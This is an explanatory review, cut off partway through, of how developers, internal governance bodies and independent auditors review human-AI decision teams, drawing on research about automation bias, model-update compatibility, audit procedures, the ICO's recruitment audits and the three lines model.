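# External review of human-AI decision teams by developers, organisations and independent audit committees

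## Human-AI decision teams and who reviews them from outside

A human-AI decision team is one or more people and an AI system that make decisions together. Usually the AI recommends and a person decides. For example, software marks a suspicious region on a scan for a radiologist who writes the diagnosis, or computes a risk score for a judge who sets bail. Courts, police forces, hospitals and welfare agencies use such teams, and laws in many countries require a person to have the final say because lawmakers expect that person to catch the AI's mistakes. The team cannot easily check whether this happens, because people do not know about the errors they have overlooked. In an external review, someone outside the team periodically examines its work, reports problems and checks that changes followed. The reviewer may come from the developer (which builds and supplies the AI), a governance body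 inside the deploying organisation (whose staff use the AI), or an audit committee independent of both.

In a hypothetical benefits office, ten caseworkers decide 24,000 claims a year, and every claim reaches them with an AI recommendation to approve or refuse. Each caseworker decides 2,400 claims a year, or about eleven a day over 220 working days. They are not bound by the recommendation, but an outside reviewer would have to find out whether, at that pace, they really decide the claims or mostly confirm what the AI recommends.

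### The decision cycle

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a team's work as a cycle of four steps. The environment supplies a case, x. The AI suggests an action, h(x), which may be wrong. The person makes a decision, u. The environment then returns a reward, r, which depends on the decision, on the best available action (unknown to the team when it decides) and on penalties for things such as the time spent. The team's performance is the sum of r over many cycles. As the cycles repeat, the person forms a mental model of which cases the AI gets right, and the results depend heavily on how accurate that model is.

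When a claim arrives at the benefits office, the AI recommends approving or refusing it, and the caseworker either accepts the recommendation or overrides it by deciding differently. The last step, learning whether the decision was right, is less straightforward than in the model. If the office wrongly refuses a claim, it may learn of the mistake only when the claimant appeals, and people with good grounds do not always appeal. A later check may or may not catch a wrongly approved claim. The office therefore does not always learn the result of a decision, and the errors it discovers are not a representative sample of the errors the team made.

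Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full and found that they used "team" for very different arrangements, from one person taking advice to whole groups coordinating around a system. Only 20 of the papers specified who could see the AI's output. A reviewer of the benefits office should establish on the first day whether the caseworker sees the recommendation before or after reading the claim, whether a supervisor also sees it, and who has authority to depart from it. The ten caseworkers share one system, but each develops their own habits in using it, so an average over the office can hide a single caseworker who never disagrees with its recommendations.

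### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers first described the tendency in aviation, and it has persisted with newer technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their choices. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) names public administration among the high-stakes fields where it has become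 a critical problem.

The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and twelve of the remaining forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and the experimenters chose the error rate, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine and cannot predict how often a particular clinic will make mistakes.

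The opposite failing is unwarranted distrust, the rejection of recommendations that were right. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, trace it to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in one's own ability. Green gives an example from American courts, where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A single override doesn't prove distrust, since the judge may have known something the score left out, but such a pattern is hard to justify over hundreds of cases.

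An office can accept too many of an AI system's wrong recommendations on one kind of claim and override too many of its right ones on another. Fixing one problem may worsen the other. If a manager tells caseworkers to question the system more, they may override more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones. A reviewer who counts only how often caseworkers disagree with the system cannot tell these overrides apart.

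### Why the pair needs review and not the model alone

A developer can test a model on stored cases and report its accuracy, but that figure does not measure how well a person and the model make decisions together. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its advice about them.

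In a test of the idea, paid online workers played a game of sorting objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI. Accepting correct advice earned four cents and accepting wrong advice cost sixteen; a player could also skip the advice and have the answer computed, for no gain or loss. The advice was correct 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and players could profit only by learning where the AI failed. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Teams did better when the update introduced no new errors, but when it moved the errors to new kinds of object, they did worse than teams that had received no update, because players had to relearn when to trust the AI. The game deliberately removed the expertise that real caseworkers have, but the effect does not depend on ignorance of the task and can occur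 whenever a system changes after a person has learned when to trust it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reported the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, the combinations performed much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) on tasks that required choosing among fixed options, such as deciding a benefits claim.

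The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). The paper illustrates this with work by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to rely on themselves. Results varied enormously between experiments, so an office cannot infer its own performance from the average.

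Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. The newest synthesis for generative AI is *AutoAnalysis*, by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), who used AI agents to find, screen and code the literature, yielding 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 comparisons could address the second point. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, a link the team treats as exploratory. They checked the automated coding on 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

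Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) challenge the pessimistic reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and checked whether participants had a chance to learn. Mostly they did not. The typical study ran a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. In the ten studies that gave such feedback, the human-AI combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In the others it tended to do slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten may explain the difference.

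Even so, the reply matters for the benefits office, because the office resembles the studies without feedback. A caseworker who never hears how a refused claim turned out has little chance to learn where the recommendations fail. Some of what a reviewer finds is information the caseworkers lack. It also follows that a reviewer should compare the team with the AI alone as well as with people alone.

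### Laws that rely on the person in the loop

Lawmakers were relying on human decision-makers well before this evidence accumulated. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight official guidance documents, and ten documents about contested risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stressed that staff keep their discretion. Seven went further and called for "meaningful" human input, without defining it precisely.

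Green argued that all three approaches share two flaws. First, people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. A person's rubber stamp is enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions, and people with real discretion tend to use it badly. Second, because the policies depend on oversight that mostly fails, they lend legitimacy to faulty systems and let vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff. He proposed an institutional remedy, under which an agency would have to justify the use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before starting.

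The survey was written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal; Article 14 of the Act now requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Later reviewers of the evidence are also somewhat less pessimistic. Sterz and colleagues call the findings mixed and point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They set out four conditions that an overseer must meet: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see when a change is needed, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A caseworker in the benefits office has the power, since one click overrides the system, but may lack the knowledge and may not be paying enough attention by the eleventh claim of the day.

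Green's proposal provides safeguards at adoption. It does less to address what happens two years later, when the model and the claims have changed and the caseworkers have settled into habits. Someone has to review the team again at that point.

### First-degree and second-degree oversight

Green's criticism concerned human judgement at the moment of decision. This is first-degree oversight, by people who can shape a decision while the team is making it. Second-degree oversight is by people who examine or correct decisions afterwards. Oversight is first-degree if the person could have changed the original decision, as the caseworker can on every claim. An appeals officer who reverses a refusal exercises second-degree oversight, because the claimant has already received the refusal, and so does an auditor who reads last quarter's files. A developer can do both. An engineer who sets the score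 above which the system recommends refusal exercises first-degree oversight, because the setting shapes thousands of later decisions, but the same engineer exercises second-degree oversight when reading the logs a month later.

Some would not count the caseworker as an overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in running AI systems, reserves the term for people who can step in but are not a necessary link in each decision. By that definition, a caseworker who must sign every claim is part of the process that needs overseeing. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters to reviewers because a signature on every file proves only that a person was present.

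*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight more finely, into three layers. Real-time oversight stops, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the AI, the task, the staff's work or the organisation to prevent future harm. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The real-time layer is first-degree oversight. The other two are largely retrospective, although the changes they lead to affect later decisions.

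The main example is an AI tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist who corrects the AI's report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A system designer who watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, works in the systemic layer, and a compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining works in the compliance layer. The layers describe roles, so one person may fill several. For example, the radiologist who overrides a wrong output can also report the pattern to those who oversee the whole system.

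### The three outside reviewers and the loop they repeat

An outside reviewer is someone who took no part in the decisions under review, so a radiologist who reports her own overrides does not qualify. The developer of a benefits office's model can often compare the office with other customers and can retrain the model, but it has no authority over how the caseworkers spend their day. A governance body inside the office, such as a committee separate from the caseworkers, has that authority but answers to the management that bought the system. An independent audit committee has no stake in the developer or the office, but it depends on others to give it access to records and to make any changes.

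HCIL (2020), the human-computer interaction laboratory of the University of Maryland, had already grouped safeguards in much the same way. The first group was engineering practices such as bias testing. The second was internal review boards and near-miss reporting within an organisation. The third was independent oversight of an industry, with accounting firms as external auditors.

Gaube and colleagues set out four steps for reviewers at every layer: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. In the head-scan example, the steps look like this for a single patient and for the hospital as a whole.

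| Step | One scan | Many scans |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The radiologist spots a false alarm or a missed bleed | Dashboards summarise trends for the clinical safety officer |
| Assess risk | The radiologist judges that the wrong output endangers the patient | The safety officer weighs the effects of over- and under-treatment |
| Decide | The radiologist chooses to override the AI | The radiology governance committee limits the AI to certain patient groups |
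| Intervene | The radiologist changes the report | The clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor |

The steps form a loop because an intervention changes what is being monitored, so its effect has to be checked in the next round. In the benefits office, a governance body might sample decided claims along with the system's recommendations, consider how a wrong refusal would harm a claimant, decide whether to change the caseworkers' instructions or the system, and make the change. Some months later it would draw a new sample to see whether the caseworkers now decide differently.

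## Review by the developer of the AI

The developer is the only one of the three outside reviewers that can change the model. It knows more than the other two about how the model works but less about the people who use it, so its review has to combine its technical records with information from deploying organisations.

### What a developer can and cannot see

The developer of the benefits office's system knows which version produced each recommendation, what data that version was trained on and how it performed on test cases. If the developer supplies many offices, it can also spot errors that no single office would notice. Five strange refusals of self-employed claimants in one office could be chance, but the same pattern in forty offices suggests a fault in the model.

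Such comparisons are easiest when all customers share one model. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes audits by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, of companies whose AI tools find, screen or assess job candidates. Most of these companies trained and tested a single model on data from all the recruiters they served. Others gave each recruiter a separate version that learned only from that recruiter's candidates. This limits the reuse of personal data, but versions that learn from different data can diverge. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) imagines a doctor who enters the same details at two hospitals and gets two different diagnoses from what is nominally one system. The developer of such a system cannot assume that an error at one site also occurs at the other.

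The developer usually cannot see the workplace, the final decision or the outcome. It does not know whether a caseworker reads the claim before looking at the recommendation, or how many colleagues were off sick that week. The decision may be recorded in the office's own case files, and a successful appeal may come months later. Engineers may also misjudge how people use their product. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) cites research that found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and web journalism.

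### Monitoring after release

Monitoring after release means checking how a system performs in use, and the EU's AI Act requires this kind of monitoring for high-risk systems. The developer first needs data from the organisations that deploy the system, including at least each recommendation, the version that made it, the person's decision and any later correction. One developer in the ICO's audits, whose tool graded written job applications, tracked how many grades recruiters changed, reviewed those grades and checked a random sample of the rest. Another relied on recruiters to report unsuitable candidates that its search tool had suggested, but had not told them that it did or given them a way to report.

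The developer also needs a legal basis for using this data. Under UK law, a company that handles personal data only on a customer's instructions may not reuse it for its own purposes. If it uses the data to improve a model for all its customers, it takes on legal responsibility for that use. The ICO found that many contracts were vague about each party's role, so the parties should settle this before monitoring begins.

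The developer checks the data for drift over time and for clusters of error. Suppose caseworkers across all offices override 6% of recommendations, but 25% of those about self-employed claimants. If the rate for self-employed claimants is high in every office, the model is the likely cause. If it is high in only one, the developer should ask that office about its data entry or its managers' instructions. Override data do not reveal cases where the AI is wrong and the caseworker agrees with it, so the ICO suggests checking random samples as well as cases that look risky, such as those with ambiguous inputs or unexpected outputs.

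Many of the recruitment companies also tested for bias with the "four-fifths rule", which requires the selection rate for every group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. For example, if half of the male candidates pass a screening stage, at least 40% of the female candidates should pass. The test depends on accurate data about which group each candidate belongs to. Several companies guessed gender and ethnicity, often from candidates' names, but generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough for this purpose.

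After finding a problem, the developer has to trace its cause. Hatherley describes three common reasons why a model's training data stop matching the cases it receives. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same facts arrive in a different format. The population may change, as when wealthier people move into a poor area. Behaviour may also change, as when many more patients ask to be tested for a rare disease after a celebrity is diagnosed with it. The equivalents in a benefits office might be a new claim form, a factory closure and a publicity campaign. The screen layout or the caseload may also be the cause, and the developer can learn about the caseload only from the deploying organisation.

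The remedy may be a change to the interface or to the model. Hatherley distinguishes three ways of updating a model. In conventional updating, the developer makes occasional fixes after users or an audit report a problem. In dynamic updating, the developer monitors performance constantly but still releases separate updates. In continuous updating, new data continually feed back into the model. Continuous updating can respond fastest, but the system may change again before a reviewer finishes examining it.

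Developers should be careful about treating overrides as corrections. One recruitment company had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch, relying on the tool being "at least better than random". Recruiters changed grades they thought were wrong, and the tool learned from the changes. The ICO noted that the grades were only indicative and that recruiters had been trained on this point, but said such a standard would usually not be enough for a tool that makes decisions without human intervention. The arrangement is weak even with a person involved, because automation bias means recruiters will leave some wrong grades unchanged, and unwarranted distrust means some of their changes will be mistakes. A developer should check a sample of both changed and unchanged grades against independently established answers before using them for training.

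### The internal audit procedure

A developer can look for likely failures before a system is in use and can be monitored. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for this called SMACTR, after its five stages. It is meant for employees separate from the product team to carry out before a system's launch. They borrowed from industries with long traditions of auditing. They took failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace, to search methodically for the ways a design could fail, and the design history file from medical device makers, to keep a complete record of how a product came about.

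| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the system's purpose and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify who built the system, interview them and begin the FMEA | Stakeholder map; report of interviews and fieldwork; overview of the system |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | Checklist; model cards; datasheets |
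| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Test results; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to do | Final risk analysis; plan for fixes; design history file; summary report |

A model card describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people, while a datasheet describes how a dataset was created. The product team should write both during development. If they are missing, the auditors can write them or require the team to do so.

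Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy and two clients. One wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. During mapping, the auditors note that false alarms could overwhelm staff and separate families, while missed cases could leave a child injured or dead. The other wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The stakes are lower, but the auditors find that the booth may fail people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. In the reflection stage, the company can go ahead with the booth after changes such as more varied training data, but it may halt or cancel the screening tool. Because both cases are hypothetical, they show how an audit would proceed but not how many problems it would catch.

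The procedure tests whether a product meets its maker's stated principles, not whether people make good decisions with it. In the mapping stage, reviewers interview engineers and others close to development. To review the benefits office, a developer would also have to interview caseworkers and watch them use the system.

Some later work adds documents that cover the period after launch. Hatherley proposes "update cards", which would list what had changed in each new version, including its accuracy, training data and known limits. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees a system, what they monitor and how they can intervene. These documents help only if someone keeps them current. Data protection impact assessments, for example, set out the risks to people's privacy and how to reduce them. One company in the ICO's audits had not revised its assessments since 2019,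 despite several significant changes to its tool.

### Why a better model can make a worse team

An update can remove more errors than it adds and still make the team's decisions worse. Bansal and colleagues saw this in their sorting game, where the AI's errors followed a simple rule, such as failing on every object that was both blue and square. The update kept that rule for one group of players and narrowed it for a second, for example to small blue squares. For a third group, it made the AI fail on objects it had previously judged correctly, and only this group did worse than with no update. These players got feedback after every round, and their results levelled off again as they learned the new rule. Caseworkers seldom hear how a claim turned out, so they could take much longer to adjust.

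To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score, C, for an update:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. The team then tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. For each of three prediction tasks, they trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, and averaged results over 500 runs. The table gives the change in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), followed by the compatibility score.

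| Prediction | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 to 0.72; C = 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73; C = 0.53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | 0.72 to 0.77; C = 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.80; C = 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77; C = 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.84; C = 0.76 |

Every replacement was better overall, but each got wrong at least 24% of the cases its predecessor had got right, and the worst got 60% of them wrong. The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is larger than most real updates, so these figures do not predict the effect of a typical release, but they show that a developer cannot infer compatibility from better accuracy.

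A developer can use the same reasoning to check an update before release. Suppose the benefits office's current model is right on 90% of its 24,000 yearly claims and the new one on 93%, with a compatibility score of 0.97. Errors fall from 2,400 to 1,680. The new model fixes 1,368 of the old errors and leaves 1,032, but it also makes 648 new ones, because it gets 3% of the 21,600 previously correct claims wrong. Suppose also that caseworkers have learned where the old model fails and correct 60% of its errors, but correct only 10% of the new ones. Before the update, 40% of the 2,400 errors became wrong decisions, which is 960. After it, 40% of the 1,032 remaining old errors and 90% of the 648 new ones do, which is 996. The office therefore makes more wrong decisions with the more accurate model, even before counting the correct recommendations that caseworkers override out of habit.

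In general, let F be the number of errors that the update fixes and N the number it adds. Let k be the catch rate (the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people correct) for familiar errors, and k′ the catch rate for new ones. If people catch the fixed errors and the remaining old ones at the same rate, more wrong recommendations get through after the update whenever

N × (1 − k′) > F × (1 − k).

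The developer can count F and N by running both versions on the same cases with known answers. It needs the deploying organisation's help to estimate the catch rates. If it cannot get those estimates, it can at least try a pessimistic value for k′, since nobody has yet had a chance to learn to recognise the new errors.

An overall score can also hide where the new errors fall. In the example of the doctor whose hospital replaces a 95% accurate system with a 98% accurate one, at most 2% of all predictions can be new errors, so the compatibility score must be at least about 0.98. But if elderly patients make up a tenth of the total and all the errors concern them, the new system is wrong about one elderly patient in five, and these are the patients for whom the doctor trusts it. The developer should therefore calculate the score separately for each kind of case that users would recognise, and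 pay most attention to those where users rarely override the system.

If the check reveals a problem, the developer can retrain the model. Bansal and colleagues did this by minimising L + λD, where L is the usual penalty for errors, D counts that penalty again for cases that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of D. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but later gains reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by tailoring updates to individual users, and the results varied widely between users.

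Researchers on newer systems call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *FlipGuard* (2024) traces the term to work on image classification by Yan and colleagues in 2021. The negative flip rate, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines it, is 1 − C. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% in some updates of language models, with more flips when the new model was only slightly better. Extra training reduced the flips and kept most of the gains. The models in that study are now old, but the 2026 paper still found no signal that reliably predicts which correct answers an update will make wrong. For now, a developer has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers.

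### Telling users what changed

Even a compatible update changes some recommendations, and users have to know which ones. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when even experts cannot work out why the new version of a model treats the same case differently from the old one. A better overall accuracy figure does not help a caseworker decide which version was right about a particular claim. Hatherley also sees limits to update cards because they describe only general characteristics of the model, are impractical if it changes every other day, and give busy people more to read.

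Showing people examples of how an update changes an AI's behaviour may work better than only telling them about it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct a software agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent switched to a new policy (a set of rules for choosing its moves), which could be better or worse. One group received only a notice of the update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side, on the same grid as before, on a random grid, or on the grid where their scores differed most. People who saw the grid with the largest difference in scores were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped. The demonstrations also made people less likely to assume that an update was an improvement.

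The task was a simple game, and participants had a reason to favour updates based on their own corrections. Still, the method would be easy to try in a benefits office. Along with the usual release note, the developer could show caseworkers a few past claims on which the old and new versions disagree, chosen from the types of claim where the new version makes the most new errors.

### What the 2024 audits found

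The ICO's audits give an unusually direct view of how developers check their own systems. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its staff read companies' policies and design documents and interviewed their privacy and technical staff. They looked at tools that suggested job candidates, scored applications or assessed people through games and interviews, but not at generative AI or the processing of biometric data. They made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part.

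Most developers tested accuracy before launch and repeated the tests at least periodically afterwards, especially before an update. Most also had people review some of the AI's outputs, but when this review was informal, reviewers typically had no training and worked inconsistently. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics. Others collected far more personal information than they needed, in some cases to build large databases from social media and job sites without the candidates' knowledge.

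The effect of the ICO's audits is less clear. In a statement released with the report, ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies had implemented its recommendations. The report itself says only that the regulator followed up with certain companies where serious risks remained, and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations. The audits were also voluntary, so the companies may have been more confident of their practices than the rest of the market. Because the ICO was checking compliance with data protection law, it did not measure whether recruiters chose better candidates with the tools than without them.

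### The conflict of interest

A developer that reviews its own product has reasons to find it sound. Bad findings can reduce sales, and blaming the users is convenient when a team performs poorly. The ICO found that some companies had tried to pass all responsibility for legal compliance to the recruiters who bought their tools. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can become a way of managing a company's reputation.

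Raji and colleagues propose that auditors follow a fixed procedure, so that others can see whether they left anything out, and keep records from which someone else can reconstruct the main decisions. The ethical review should include independent experts and people from groups the system could harm. These measures make it harder to hide a problem, but the company still decides which systems to audit and whether to act on the results. Raji and colleagues regard internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

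Outside testers can help. The ICO suggests hiring them to test for bias or review source code, and periodically changing the firms that assess security to keep the findings independent. The choice of test is equally important. One recruitment company had no internal test for bias and relied on an outside organisation that used only artificial data. A developer should let outside testers work with real cases and give the results to its customers.

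Customers can then ask what a developer tested, on which cases and what it changed afterwards, but many may not be equipped to do so. The ICO later reported that many employers had either failed to complete an impact assessment before using candidates' data or produced one that did too little to reduce the risks, according to Mondaq's summary, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

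## Review by the organisation's own governance body

Reviewers inside a deploying organisation can change how its staff work, but they answer to the management that bought the system. Organisations faced this problem in finance and risk management long before AI, and many deal with it by dividing review among people who are more and less closely involved in the work.

### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) calls this division the three lines model. The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and manage its risks from day to day. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance officers, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and examines whether the organisation is managing its risks properly. In July 2026, the IIA replaced its older paper on the model with a new statement aimed mainly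 at boards (IIA, *Statements of Position*). Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

The model leaves each organisation to assign the roles and powers. The benefits office might do so as follows.

| Line | What it checks | Reports to | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: team leader | A few decided claims from each caseworker; whether there is time to read the evidence | Head of operations | A single decision before the letter goes out; one caseworker's use of the recommendations |
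| Second: compliance officer | Patterns across caseworkers and types of claim; whether decisions are lawful | Governance committee, with a direct line to the board | Recommendations on a whole type of claim, if the board has granted that power |
| Third: internal auditor | Whether the checks by the team leader and compliance officer take place and catch errors | The board's audit committee | Nothing directly, but the auditor can ask the board to act |

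The internal auditor cannot stop the system, because that is a management decision the auditor might later have to judge. According to the IIA's older paper, internal auditors should make no such decisions and should give no assurance on activities they run or have recently run. An auditor who helped write the office's rules on overrides could not review them the following year. The auditor's influence comes from the board, which hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can hold meetings without managers present.

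The compliance officer is less independent than internal audit. Even when second-line staff such as compliance officers report directly to the board, the IIA regards them as "never fully independent from management", because their advice forms part of management's decisions. A governance committee that includes managers has the same weakness, so internal audit should review the committee as well as the caseworkers.

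Internal auditors have begun to examine AI, but surveys show little about how closely they do so. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. Such an assessment may only confirm that the organisation has an AI policy. According to Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, most organisations have one, but far fewer test whether it works. In a survey described by Gaetano (2026) in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or outside audiences, which means earlier checks had missed them.

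A customer should not assume that the developer has its own third line (internal audit). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies that twelve AI companies had published on catastrophic risks. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit, although a company may do more than it writes down.

### Employers that thought a person was deciding

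The first line can fail unnoticed, because a process in which a person clicks the final button looks like human decision-making. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence the UK regulator gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) points out that the regulator signalled that enforcement may follow.

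The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes how the mistake arises. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected by hand who went through. But managers had many applications to handle, so they concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to review the low ones. In one case study, a tool rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated.

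The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Choosing the weights behind the scores does not count, because that happens long before any decision about a particular candidate. The test applies to each candidate separately, so a single hiring round can contain both human and solely automated decisions. An employer that finds solely automated decisions must either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or apply the safeguards that UK law requires for automated ones.

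These employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that it did not conduct an audit, so the inquiry cannot establish how common the mistake is. It does suggest that a governance body could miss the mistake by asking only whether a person decides every claim, since the answer at the benefits office will be yes. The office's committee should ask what caseworkers do when the AI recommends refusal, and look at those files separately from the approvals.

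### Questioning and case meetings in hospitals

Hospitals have long checked whether someone has thought about a decision by asking them to explain it. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) analyses how clinical teams in England and Wales oversee decisions and what AI might change. It uses a framework by Elinor Ostrom, a scholar of institutions, to examine "rules in use", the working rules, written or unwritten, that people learn on the job. The analysis draws mainly on published literature, so it identifies risks but does not measure how often they occur.

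Senior doctors question junior ones about the reasons for a recommendation and how certain they are, which also trains the juniors. Specialists from several disciplines meet to agree on treatment plans. Each admitted patient has a named consultant who is responsible for the case, while the other clinicians remain answerable for their own part in it. Junior doctors' careers depend partly on how seniors assess them, so they may hesitate to challenge a senior colleague or even to mention relevant facts.

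AI could disrupt how senior doctors supervise and train junior doctors. A junior doctor can explain their own reasoning but perhaps not the model's, and an error caused by flawed data or drift is harder to notice on the ward than a misunderstanding that comes out in conversation. People may also defer to the model's recommendation and end the discussion too early. If AI takes over routine tasks, junior doctors may miss the practice that would have taught them to oversee such work later. Senior doctors also have fewer professional reasons to supervise software than to train a junior colleague.

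The people who understand the software often lack seniority. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 report for the National Health Service that found few digital specialists in senior positions and linked the difficulty of keeping them to administrative-grade pay. Morgan and colleagues suggest that senior data scientists could join the case meetings and question the AI alongside the clinicians. They prefer the phrase "team in the loop" to "human in the loop" because a group usually oversees important decisions.

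The benefits office could adopt a weekly case meeting, in which each caseworker would explain one or two decisions to colleagues, including some in which they accepted the system's recommendation. "The system recommended it" would not count as a reason. The team leader should speak last, so that junior staff do not simply agree with them, and a data analyst should attend to answer questions about the model.

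### Working practices around the AI

Case meetings take time, and people will admit doubts in them only if their managers support it. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes the organisational conditions for using AI well, based on interviews and group discussions at two manufacturers. Both worked on predictive maintenance, in which software looks for signs that a machine is about to fail.

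The first case is the chassis division of a German car maker, with about 1,500 staff. The software sent warnings to plant operators, who decided whether to act on them. Early tests produced many false alarms, and each one required an inspection on site. Operators therefore often let warnings accumulate and judged which were urgent. An auditor who read only the official workflow might miss this practice, even though it determined which warnings people acted on promptly.

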